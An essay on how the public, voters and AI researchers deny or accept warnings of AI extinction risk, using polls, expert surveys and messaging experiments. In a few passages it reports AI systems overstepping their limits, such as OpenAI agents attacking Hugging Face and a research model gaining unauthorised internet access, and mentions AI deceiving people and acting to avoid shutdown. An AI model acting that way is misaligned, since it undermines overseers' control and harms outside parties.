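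YouGov's early 2026 question referred to "a technology" without naming AI, so the 41 per cent could include people worried about nuclear weapons. That should make the figure higher than it would be for AI alone. Yet when YouGov asked 20,810 adults in 2023 about AI ending the human race, 46 per cent were concerned. Opinion may have changed between the two surveys, but naming AI may also bring to mind a danger that "a technology" does not.

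Repeating the same question is a better way to detect change. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals who were concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed level, at 45 and 44 per cent. This difference suggests that party loyalties influence the answers, but it does not show which side is judging the evidence better.

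### Is AI too weak, or is there nothing to be done?

A volunteer campaigning for PauseAI, a group that wants a pause in developing the most powerful AI, spoke with college students and people in the street. The objection they raised most often was that AI would not be very powerful, and the second most common was that nobody could do anything about the risk. The same two objections dominated the YouTube comments the volunteer had read. A third objection, that the people warning about AI were lying to promote AI companies, came up often online but rarely in person.

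On this account, capability denial is the most common response and a form of implicatory denial comes second, if the people who say nothing can be done accept the danger. But this is one volunteer's anecdote, with no counts. The people who stop to talk to a campaigner in the street may be unusual, and many of these were students. People who already agreed had no objection to record, and those who thought the idea ridiculous may have walked on. Strangers also tend to offer whatever objection is quickest to say. The report can help decide which answers to include in a survey, but it cannot show how common any of them is.

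In YouGov's early 2026 survey of 2,177 adults, 19 per cent said that some technology was already more intelligent than people, 46 per cent thought this would probably happen eventually, and only 23 per cent thought it unlikely. This evidence is rough, since a machine could be more intelligent than people without being able to overpower them. Still, the result makes it doubtful that most Americans reject the warnings because they expect machines to remain less intelligent than people.

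The volunteer could still be right about the people who object. In the same survey, 45 per cent were not concerned about a technology ending the human race. If this group included all of the 23 per cent who doubted machine intelligence, about half of it, or 22 per cent of all adults, would be unconcerned for some other reason. They might think intelligent machines would be harmless or controllable, or not have made up their minds.

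Some people may doubt the risks of AI because they don't know what it can do. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, tested people's knowledge as well as their opinions. Just under half correctly judged AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer correctly judged its ability to act to avoid being shut down. People who scored highly were more likely to see the risks as a good reason not to develop expert-level or superhuman AI. This fits the explanation that some doubt comes from ignorance, but people who already worry about AI may also read more about it.

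### The least-measured form

None of these polls included a question about whether the 2026 break-ins were ordinary security failures or early signs of losing control, so they provide little evidence about interpretive denial. A few results are indirectly relevant. In Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought that the AI leaders issuing warnings believed their own warnings. Some of the rest may have been unsure, rather than convinced that the warnings were a sales pitch.

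Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, suggests that people doubt the sincerity of researchers who warn of extinction partly because they discuss it in a calm, technical tone. He accepts that the researchers mean what they say, but he thinks most people who expected a 10 to 50 per cent chance of extinction next year would be terrified. This is one writer's impression, but it could be tested by giving two groups the same warning in different tones.

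Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two per cent chose humans and 33 per cent chose AI agents. Those who chose humans may be replacing a strange danger with a more familiar one, but people who misuse AI could also cause a catastrophe, so these respondents could still take the warnings very seriously.

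The clearest parallel to the German climate change questionnaire, which separates global from personal severity, concerns employment. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate March poll, 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 per cent of workers were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Some of the unconcerned workers may be deceiving themselves, but they could also all be right, since AI could reduce the total number of jobs without affecting most of the people who have one now.

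### What people want done

People who accept a danger and want the government to act on it are not denying its implications. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Asked about the pace of development, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. However, telling a pollster that you support a rule takes much less effort than campaigning for it.

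Many people also doubt that support will lead to anything. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 67 per cent said the government probably or certainly would not act. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Americans had little confidence in either party to manage AI. A voter who fears extinction but trusts neither party to prevent it has no reason to choose between them on that basis, and would rank AI low even if they worried about it every day.

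SmarterArticles puts more emphasis on the fact that people who say AI may destroy humanity keep using chatbots. But one person's use of a chatbot adds almost nothing to the danger, much as one Bygdaby resident's driving added almost nothing to global warming. People can also use AI and be wary of it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 27 per cent of Americans surveyed used AI every day, but fewer than one in ten would let it make final decisions on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, says that people adopt AI because it is useful, convenient or expected of them, but worry about it taking over high-stakes tasks.

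### The November elections

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 came eight weeks after the September warnings, so they offer a test of whether belief in the risk had made AI a priority for voters. The economy still ranked far ahead of AI. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an October survey of 1,119 adults in which 85 per cent named the economy among the most important issues for their vote and 35 per cent named AI. On election day, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes the pollster Brent Buchanan, who said after the election that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent.

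The share of people who named AI as an important issue also depended on the wording of the question. It was 35 per cent when people could name many issues, 6 per cent when The Argument limited them to two, and 1 per cent when Buchanan's firm asked what drove their vote. The same person could be in the 35 per cent and not the 1 per cent without being inconsistent. Because these figures come from different questions, they cannot show whether the September warnings made AI a higher priority. AI was already becoming more important to voters before the warnings. Gizmodo reported in the spring that it ranked only 29th of 39 issues but had risen more than any other.

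Voters did act on AI, though it is not obvious that extinction risk was the reason. Mills reports that opponents of data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centre development and rejected 13 that would have helped it. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) adds that Democrats who took a hard line against data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from the Republicans.

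In March, Quinnipiac offered opponents of a local data centre three possible reasons for their opposition. Electricity costs were a reason for 72 per cent, water use for 64 per cent and noise for 41 per cent. Someone who wanted to slow the development of superintelligence had no way to say so. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought that broader anxieties about AI affected how people saw the buildings. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called them "soulless" and worried about surveillance. A vote against a data centre may therefore express several fears, and nobody knows how often fear of extinction is among them.

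SmarterArticles had written in October that "nothing happened" after the warnings. That claim is too strong given the ballot measures, and the evidence for it was weak. SmarterArticles called a march of about 300 people in London the most exact measure of the gap between belief and behaviour, but the march took place in February, six months before the warnings. It also observed that AI was absent from the sixteen worries in a Gallup survey in March, but Gallup had not included it in the list, so its absence does not show what people would have chosen.

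### Beyond the United States

Americans are unusually concerned about AI. In an international survey by the Pew Research Center, people who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited by over two to one on average. In the United States the ratio was about five to one, tied for the highest in the survey. This is a reason not to apply The Argument's 25 per cent to other countries. But the survey can't be used to estimate any form of denial in those countries, because it asked about general feelings towards AI. Someone can be excited about new medicines while fearing extinction, or dislike AI while thinking the extinction argument absurd.

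### What a better survey would ask

Researchers cannot fill the gap by combining separate polls. Suppose 73 per cent of Americans are concerned about human survival, as in Quinnipiac's poll, and 35 per cent consider AI important to their vote, as in the October survey. The share who are concerned but do not consider AI important to their vote could be anywhere from 38 per cent, if everyone who considers it important is also concerned, to 65 per cent, if everyone who does not consider it important is concerned. To narrow this range, researchers would have to ask the same people both questions.

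To identify implicatory denial, a survey needs to ask each person about five things.

| Subject | Possible question | What the answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | "What is the chance that AI will kill or permanently disempower most people by 2050?" | Whether the person accepts the forecast |
| Meaning | "Is that chance serious, and were the 2026 break-ins a sign of it?" (asked separately) | How the person interprets the number and the events |
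| Duty | "Should someone in your position do anything about it?" | Whether the person accepts a responsibility |
| Means | "What could you do that might help, and what would it cost you?" | Whether inaction may be justified |
| Action | "Have you done it?" | Whether the person has acted |

The belief question should allow people to answer "I don't know", and interviewers should ask anyone who gives a very low number why they chose it. That would separate those who think AI will stay weak from those who expect it to be harmless or under control. Researchers should ask about voting priorities before they mention extinction, because mentioning it first could affect how people rank those priorities.

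Researchers should also check the answer about action. At the end, the interviewer could offer to send the person's legislator a short message about AI, with a choice of several policies. This would take a minute, and the choice would keep researchers from mistaking opposition to one policy for a refusal to act. People who reject every policy should be able to write their own message or decline and explain why.

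The 25 per cent in The Argument's poll amounts to about 752 people, and an invented example shows how much these questions could change that number. Suppose 150 of them expected extinction only after 2100, 250 could think of nothing that might help, 100 could not manage what they had in mind and 100 had already acted. If these groups did not overlap, 152 people would remain, or 5 per cent of the voters in the poll. Some of the 152 might say they have no duty to act, which would leave even fewer clear cases of implicatory denial.

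The real remainder could be much larger or smaller. It could also change after an accident, so researchers would need to ask the same people the same questions again, with the same wording. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI are rare.

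## Which forms appear among AI researchers and developers

Like polls of voters, most surveys of AI researchers cover either how likely a catastrophe is or what respondents worry about, but not both. However, researchers can usually give reasons for their answers, which show which part of a warning they reject. A smaller group, including some of the most senior people at AI companies, accepts that the risk is high but continues to build AI.

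### What researchers expect and what worries them

The best-known estimates come from 2023, when the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. One question was about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median of 1,321 answers was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

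Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited to take its survey. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he declined because many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts replies to such complaints that it worded its question about AI catastrophe in four ways, and that the median answer was 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the other. That answers the objection about wording, but if researchers who dismiss the risk decline to take part, as Dietterich did, every version of the question will produce too high a figure.

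In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of asking for probabilities (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Existential risk was named by 3 per cent, and alignment and control by 4 per cent. More people named malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) or jobs (7.1 per cent). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

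Together, these surveys are weak evidence of implicatory denial, even though half of researchers put the risk at 5 per cent or more and hardly any put it first. The surveys reached different people, and a researcher who could name only one worry might choose a harm that is already happening. Stronger evidence comes from O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, in which 87 per cent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. If the 2023 median also holds for this group, at least 37 per cent of researchers see at least a 1 in 20 chance of extinction or something like it and still think the benefits match or exceed the risks. That risk would be far too high by the standards of aviation, but people can accept such a trade-off while fully aware of the danger.

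Later surveys found more alarm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds, with 272 experts in late 2025. For 18 of 24 risks, the experts put the chance of catastrophic results by 2030 above 10 per cent if companies and governments carried on as usual. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, so these figures are weak evidence about the risk of extinction. The experts also thought that AI developers and governments had the greatest responsibility to act. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. People can want that for reasons other than extinction, such as jobs, but researchers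 who want it are not dismissing every implication of the warnings.

Estimates are much higher among people who work on AI risk full-time. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave a median chance of 25 per cent that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100, from any cause. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* objected that the organisers had chosen participants partly for their beliefs and had given them memos promoting one side's priorities.

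### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 experts about the reasons for their views on existential risk. Field based the survey's statements on common objections from interviews with AI researchers, and defined "AGI" as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Agreed | Form of denial |
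|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 43% | Literal, about the size of the risk |
| "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" | 42% | Literal, about the date |
| "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" | 37% | Literal |
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 35% | Literal |
| "Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time" | 17% | Implicatory, if the person accepts the risk |
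| "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% | None |

If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 per cent of them must have agreed both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. Someone can consistently think that the alarm is excessive and the danger still serious, so a researcher who calls the risk overstated may not be a "denier" in any useful sense.

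The objection that the danger is far off has lost the most plausibility over time. By October 2026, OpenAI had published so many mathematical results that Klainerman (2026) was discussing mathematicians' fears for the future of their profession in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*.

Field suspects that scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Sixty-three per cent of the experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that survival and resources help with almost any goal, or knew only the name. Those who knew less about the concept were more likely to call the risks overstated. Among experts familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise systems more capable than people), 15 per cent thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

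The evidence for Field's explanation is weak, though. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation. Worry may also lead people to read about safety. And Field recruited some safety researchers through a fellowship, who would naturally both know the terms and be worried. He also gave each participant one of four short texts at random, including one that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. A few minutes' reading is a poor test of whether ignorance causes scepticism, but it should have had some effect if experts had never come across the argument.

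One participant complained that the reading extrapolated naively from a graph. This objection fits none of Cohen's forms, because it concerns whether the argument supports its conclusion. A person can think an argument that AI will cause a catastrophe is bad without having an opinion on whether one will happen.

### Sorting the objections

Yampolskiy grouped the objections to AI risk under six headings: priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. These headings do not correspond to Cohen's forms. For example, "Too Far" and "Something Else is More Important" both come under priorities, but the first rejects a forecast and the second can accept it. Judging by their titles, the 35 objections in the catalogue sort roughly as follows.

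| Form | Objections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 20 | "AI doesn't have a Body and so can't Hurt Us" |
| Interpretive | 1 | "Malevolent AI is not worse than Malevolent Humans" |
| Implicatory | 8 | "Keep it Quiet" |
| None | 6 | "AI Can't be Safe" |

"AI Can't be Safe" is in the last row because it accepts the danger completely. Someone who believes it might give up or might campaign for a ban. The same row includes doubts about particular safety methods and attacks on people's credentials. The counts show how varied the objections are, not how many researchers hold each one. Another reader might put several of the objections in different rows.

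Yampolskiy also describes an "implicit" denial, almost identical to Cohen's implicatory form, in which people accept the science but do not act on it. But Yampolskiy defines AI risk denial as contradicting a scientific consensus, and the surveys show no such consensus on extinction. He allows for this by preferring the word "skepticism" for doubts about future superintelligence, because nobody can yet test such a system.

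In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstruct a complaint like Kayser-Bril's, which they call the Distraction Argument. The argument rests partly on the claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment. They find no evidence for this claim and think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT led to both the investment and the worry. They add that more investment could fund work on both present and future harms.

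On its own, the Distraction Argument fits none of Cohen's forms, because it concerns the effects of talking about the risk. A critic who concludes that people should stop discussing extinction needs a further premise. That premise may be a literal denial or an implicatory one, such as "Today's harms matter more."

### Where arguments part ways

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined what people on opposite sides of the debate about existential risk from AI disagree about. They used AI models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026, and found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones from different speakers and looked for incompatible claims. They called a disagreement "root" if it would remain after the speakers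 settled all the others.

| Type of disagreement | Share of roots | Share of all premises | Nearest form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 40.1% | 28.6% | Literal |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | Literal |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 38.6% | Literal |
| Value | 11.1% | 16.6% | Implicatory |
| Definition | About 4% | About 6% | Interpretive |

About 85 per cent of root disagreements were about what is or will be true. Speakers spent much of their time on current facts but disagreed about them far less than one would expect. In one pair, Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer and prominent sceptic, and Yampolskiy both treated extinction as unacceptable, but disagreed about whether AI's abilities would arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

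The last column of the table is not part of Koçak and colleagues' analysis. Their counts show where two people disagree without identifying either as the denier. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 extracted arguments they checked, so the extraction seems reliable. But podcast guests are not a sample of AI researchers, and someone who thinks "so what?" is unlikely to set out a chain of premises on a podcast, so the study probably misses much of whatever implicatory denial exists.

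Literal denial therefore best describes the researchers who reject the warnings, though many researchers do not reject them. The term fits only in Cohen's broad sense. The strict sense requires that sceptics half-know they are wrong, and few of these studies offer evidence on whether they do. Field's reading experiment found only that sceptics are hard to persuade.

### People who state a high risk and keep building

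Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Klainerman notes that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a figure as high as 70 per cent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These people chose to speak publicly, so their colleagues may be less worried.

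AI researchers and developers who warn of catastrophe cannot be literal or interpretive deniers of that warning. Whether they are implicatory deniers depends partly on their jobs. A safety researcher such as Hubinger may be doing the most useful thing he can, but the work of an executive who decides how fast to train the next model is much harder to reconcile with the warning.

*Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, offers several explanations for why such people carry on. One is that they have become used to the risk. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure in fifty years, while AI researchers casually discuss double-digit percentage chances of doom. Anaesthetists made a similar mistake when, for more than two decades, they accepted a death rate over a hundred times today's, apparently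 because it compared well with the rest of medicine.

Another explanation is selection, meaning that people who fully understood the danger did not start AI companies, and those who did had convinced themselves that things would go well. If so, the founders' optimism may be mistaken but sincere, which would make it disagreement rather than denial.

The supplement also suggests that some developers do not quite believe what they say, which would be denial in the strict sense. It points to a "missing mood", the lack of grief or horror in someone who says that AI will probably end the world but that there will be great companies in the meantime. The supplement offers this explanation as a guess, and it is the hardest one to test. Calm alone does not prove disbelief, since surgeons also discuss death calmly.

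A few people take another position. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has asked whether it would be "so bad" if AI killed us all and humans were not the final form of intelligent life. This is a version of "Let the Smarter Beings Win", a form of implicatory denial. It needs no neutralization because Sutton does not accept the rule that would have to be neutralized.

### "Someone else will build it"

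Most developers who accept the risk instead defend their work by saying that rivals would build the same systems anyway, that a careful company at the front can set better norms, and that AI's benefits are enormous. Critics can describe the appeal to rivals as a denial of responsibility and the appeal to benefits as an appeal to higher loyalties. As with the delinquents' excuses, these labels don't settle whether a defence is sound. A better test is whether developers act as they would if they meant what they say.

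On its own, the appeal to rivals is weaker than it looks. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 per cent if one company withdraws and 21 per cent if it stays. Rivals create nearly all the danger, but the company still adds one percentage point by staying, or 80 million deaths on average. Someone defending the decision to stay therefore has to argue that the company adds no risk, or that it lowers the risk by being more careful than whoever would replace it.

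Someone who builds superintelligence only because others would build it anyway should want everyone to stop together. The supplement *Making Sense of the Death Race* applies a version of this test to developers, who often say that if they don't build superintelligence, China will. It argues that anyone who thought both outcomes horrible would at least suggest a treaty. It adds that people did not give China as a reason when OpenAI began, so China cannot have been the original motive, although a reason discovered later may still be a good one.

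Many developers have since passed at least part of the test. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

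Companies are waiting for governments to act, and the American government defends itself in the same way, by saying that China would not stop. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Trump administration's position: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The companies and the government may each be right about the party they point to, but people who rely on the argument ought to want to find out. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests a modest first step, surveying American and Chinese AI experts about the risks and the best ways to address them.

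Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, treats the decision to let AI start designing better AI as a game in which a rival faces the same choice. If each side would rather wait as long as the other waits, it may be enough for each to check that the other has stopped. If each would race even when the other waits, an agreement needs penalties. A developer who says "they'd build it anyway" should be able to say which of these situations they think we are in.

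*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a test for individual researchers, who would pledge to leave capability work for some months, but only if enough of their peers at all the leading companies did the same. Signers would give up little until enough people had signed, so a researcher held back only by what others would do should be willing to sign. Those who refuse may have good reasons, for example that foreign companies would catch up or that managers would hire replacements. But they are then relying on more than what their peers would do, and others can examine those further reasons.

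### Setting norms and reaping benefits

A developer that claims to be setting norms should adopt burdensome rules before its rivals do, publish its own failures and say in advance what would make it stop. Anthropic's record fits this in part. It published its break-ins and later withdrew its flattering explanation of them. In October 2026 it announced that six people from the evaluator METR would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not veto the reports. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, including METR, but kept the right to redact confidential information and ask for delays. This sequence is consistent with norm-setting but does not prove that OpenAI was following Anthropic.

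The weakness of this defence is that a company has to stay near the front to have influence, which gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Someone who sincerely believes the defence would want to measure whether the company's good example outweighs the extra speed, but nobody seems to have done so.

The appeal to benefits also depends on how much harm delay would do. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then lose 60 million lives, or 0.75 per cent of the people alive. If the extra year of safety work lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, the delay would still save lives on average, even without counting future generations. To oppose the delay on these grounds, someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent would have to believe that the year's work would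 remove less than about a thirteenth of it.

That could be true, particularly if the extra year went to less careful rivals. But the size of the benefits alone can't justify haste, since most of them would still be available a year later. Amodei has stressed that his estimate leaves a 75 to 90 per cent chance that everything goes fine. This is a reason to build AI eventually, but given what he said about a slower pace, he does not treat it as a reason to hurry.

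### Whether pauses and resignations are acknowledgement

Coxon's resignation comes closest to what Cohen meant by acknowledgement. He accepted the danger, objected to it on moral grounds, gave up his job and told the public why. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, later agreed with him and said that thinking about how to stop AI from killing everyone had been "literally my day job", as Common Dreams reported. His agreement does not show that he left because of the danger. Researchers who stay are not necessarily in denial, since a worried safety researcher who leaves may be replaced by someone less worried.

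Only part of Cohen's standard applies to companies, because a company has no feelings to assess, but its managers can accept facts, take responsibility and act. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI says it then cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds.

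These two pauses were real and costly, but both were short and followed a specific failure. Managers who thought AI was an ordinary technology might have ordered them too, much as an airline grounds a type of aircraft after a fault. Ordering them required acknowledging that containment had failed, but not that there was a serious chance of catastrophe.

OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because the company acted on a warning sign before releasing the model. It cancelled a planned October release because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. OpenAI also says that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. Still, withholding a model from customers does not remove the danger inside the company, where an unreleased model did most of the damage to Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires a model to pass a review before its own staff can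 use it, which addresses that danger more directly. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Outside evaluators make it harder for a company to deceive the public or itself. They can publish findings its managers would rather not hear, but the managers decide whether to stop.

This conduct amounts to partial acknowledgement, because the companies have accepted facts they could have hidden and have given up some speed and control. Whether that is enough depends on the size of the risk and on what a longer pause would achieve.

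Implicatory denial is the only one of Cohen's forms that can fit people who state a high risk and keep building, but it does not fit all of them. It is a poor fit for people who work on safety, push for a joint slowdown or would sign a conditional pledge. It fits Elon Musk's account of himself much better. He said he had dragged his feet on AI, then decided that it was happening with or without him and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator. He also said he had reconciled himself to the possibility that it would turn out badly, because he would at least like to be alive to see it. For most executives the evidence is mixed. They could resolve much of the doubt by saying publicly which test result, or which promise from a rival, would make them stop.

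## Choosing a reply to each form

Cohen's typology implies that each form of denial needs a different reply. Someone who says AI cannot act outside its instructions has made a factual claim, which evidence can answer. Someone who calls a break-in a misconfiguration accepts the facts, so the reply has to address what "misconfiguration" means and whether the event fits. More evidence of danger should have little effect on someone who already accepts it, as most of the people Norgaard interviewed in Bygdaby did.

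To test this advice properly, researchers would have to sort people by form of denial and then try several replies on each group. No published experiment seems to have done this for AI. The closest evidence comes from climate change research.

### What climate researchers have tried

Mendy and colleagues reviewed 65 journal articles, published up to the end of 2021, on how to counter climate denial. Only 27 of them tested an intervention. The table shows some of the results.

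| What people doubted | Reply | Effect | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific agreement | Showing people a weakened version of a misleading argument in advance ("inoculation") | They resisted misinformation better | The effect lasted up to a week |
| Trend | Correcting a president's false statements | People knew the facts better | Their wider beliefs about the climate did not change |
| Attribution | Explaining how greenhouse gases warm the planet | Belief in a human cause rose more than when people read about risks | The audience has to be open-minded |
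| Impact | Discussing future scenarios in a group | Scepticism weakened or changed form | Sceptics had returned to their old positions a year later |
| Need for a response | Using military speakers | Conservatives became more concerned | Their support for climate policy did not generally rise |

Most of these replies addressed doubts about the science, which are literal denials. Evidence helped, but often only briefly or only on the point it addressed. The studies of response denial typically gave conservatives a message and measured their average beliefs, so they did not isolate people who accept the danger and do nothing. The review reports no separate results for interpretive denial.

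A later and much larger experiment, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The effects were small and mostly limited to people who were not sceptics. Making climate change feel less distant increased belief the most, while writing a letter for a child to read in the future increased policy support the most. None of the 11 increased the effort people put into a task that paid for tree planting, and about half reduced it.

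These results support part of the typology's advice, since a message that changes what people believe may not change what they do. But they also show that inaction is hard to change. A natural reply to "why should I act if nobody else does?" is that other people are acting. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* tested three such messages. None raised belief in climate change, one raised support for policy, and one, an appeal to work together, reduced tree planting.

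### The case against leading with extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. Its main evidence is a survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages drawn at random from a set of 18 and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst.

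Because people have to choose between themes, this method gives a clear ranking. It cannot show that the extinction messages failed, because one theme had to come last, even if all six made people keener to act. It also relies on people to predict their own behaviour. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs, the top-ranked theme, may therefore also fail to get people to act.

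Their recommendation goes well beyond these data. They hope that public anger about concrete harms will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and liability rules, which would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit that the anger might lead only to parental controls on chatbots, and the survey did not test which outcome is more likely.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. Their two co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. People in communication and advocacy have a professional interest in finding that better messages would produce better policy. But the four say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so their experience would have led them to expect the opposite ranking.

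### Randomised experiments on AI messages

A British trial with a stronger design reached a similar result. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, tested 11 arguments about AI on 3,467 adults. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, environmental harm scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job losses scored 58 and extinction scored 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that total does not show which arguments led them to sign.

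In Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), the lab reports that anger was more strongly associated with action than fear, anxiety or any other emotion. This does not show that making people angry would make them act. The article says the Climate Emergency Fund has given more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. The lab's funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, lists the same fund among its recent donors. The lab registered its plan in advance, which limits how much anyone's hopes could have influenced the result.

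Getting people to act is harder than worrying them. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people across three experiments. According to the summary in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), headlines about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about current harms. This helps answer "Today's harms matter more", because it suggests that people can worry about both. It does not show whether governments or funders can attend to both.

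How a message describes the harm also matters. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but those about an identifiable victim raised it more than those about statistics. Extinction has no identifiable victim yet, which may be one reason it ranks so low.

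Information seems to help most when it is new to people. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares surveyed the audience at a talk by Soares in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 9 of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the argument raised their estimate of the risk, and none lowered it. Of 10 self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The experts had not started out more sceptical than the rest, so they may already have heard the arguments. The survey had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to come, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk.

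### Whether frightening people backfires

Trippenbach and colleagues think that extinction messages fail partly because reminders of death make people defensive, though they concede that nobody has tested this directly for AI. *Appeal to fear in health care* traces the idea that fear leads to denial to Janis and Feshbach, who in 1953 described three reactions to alarming messages. People may stop paying attention, become hostile to the speaker, or avoid the message, which can include denying or minimising the threat.

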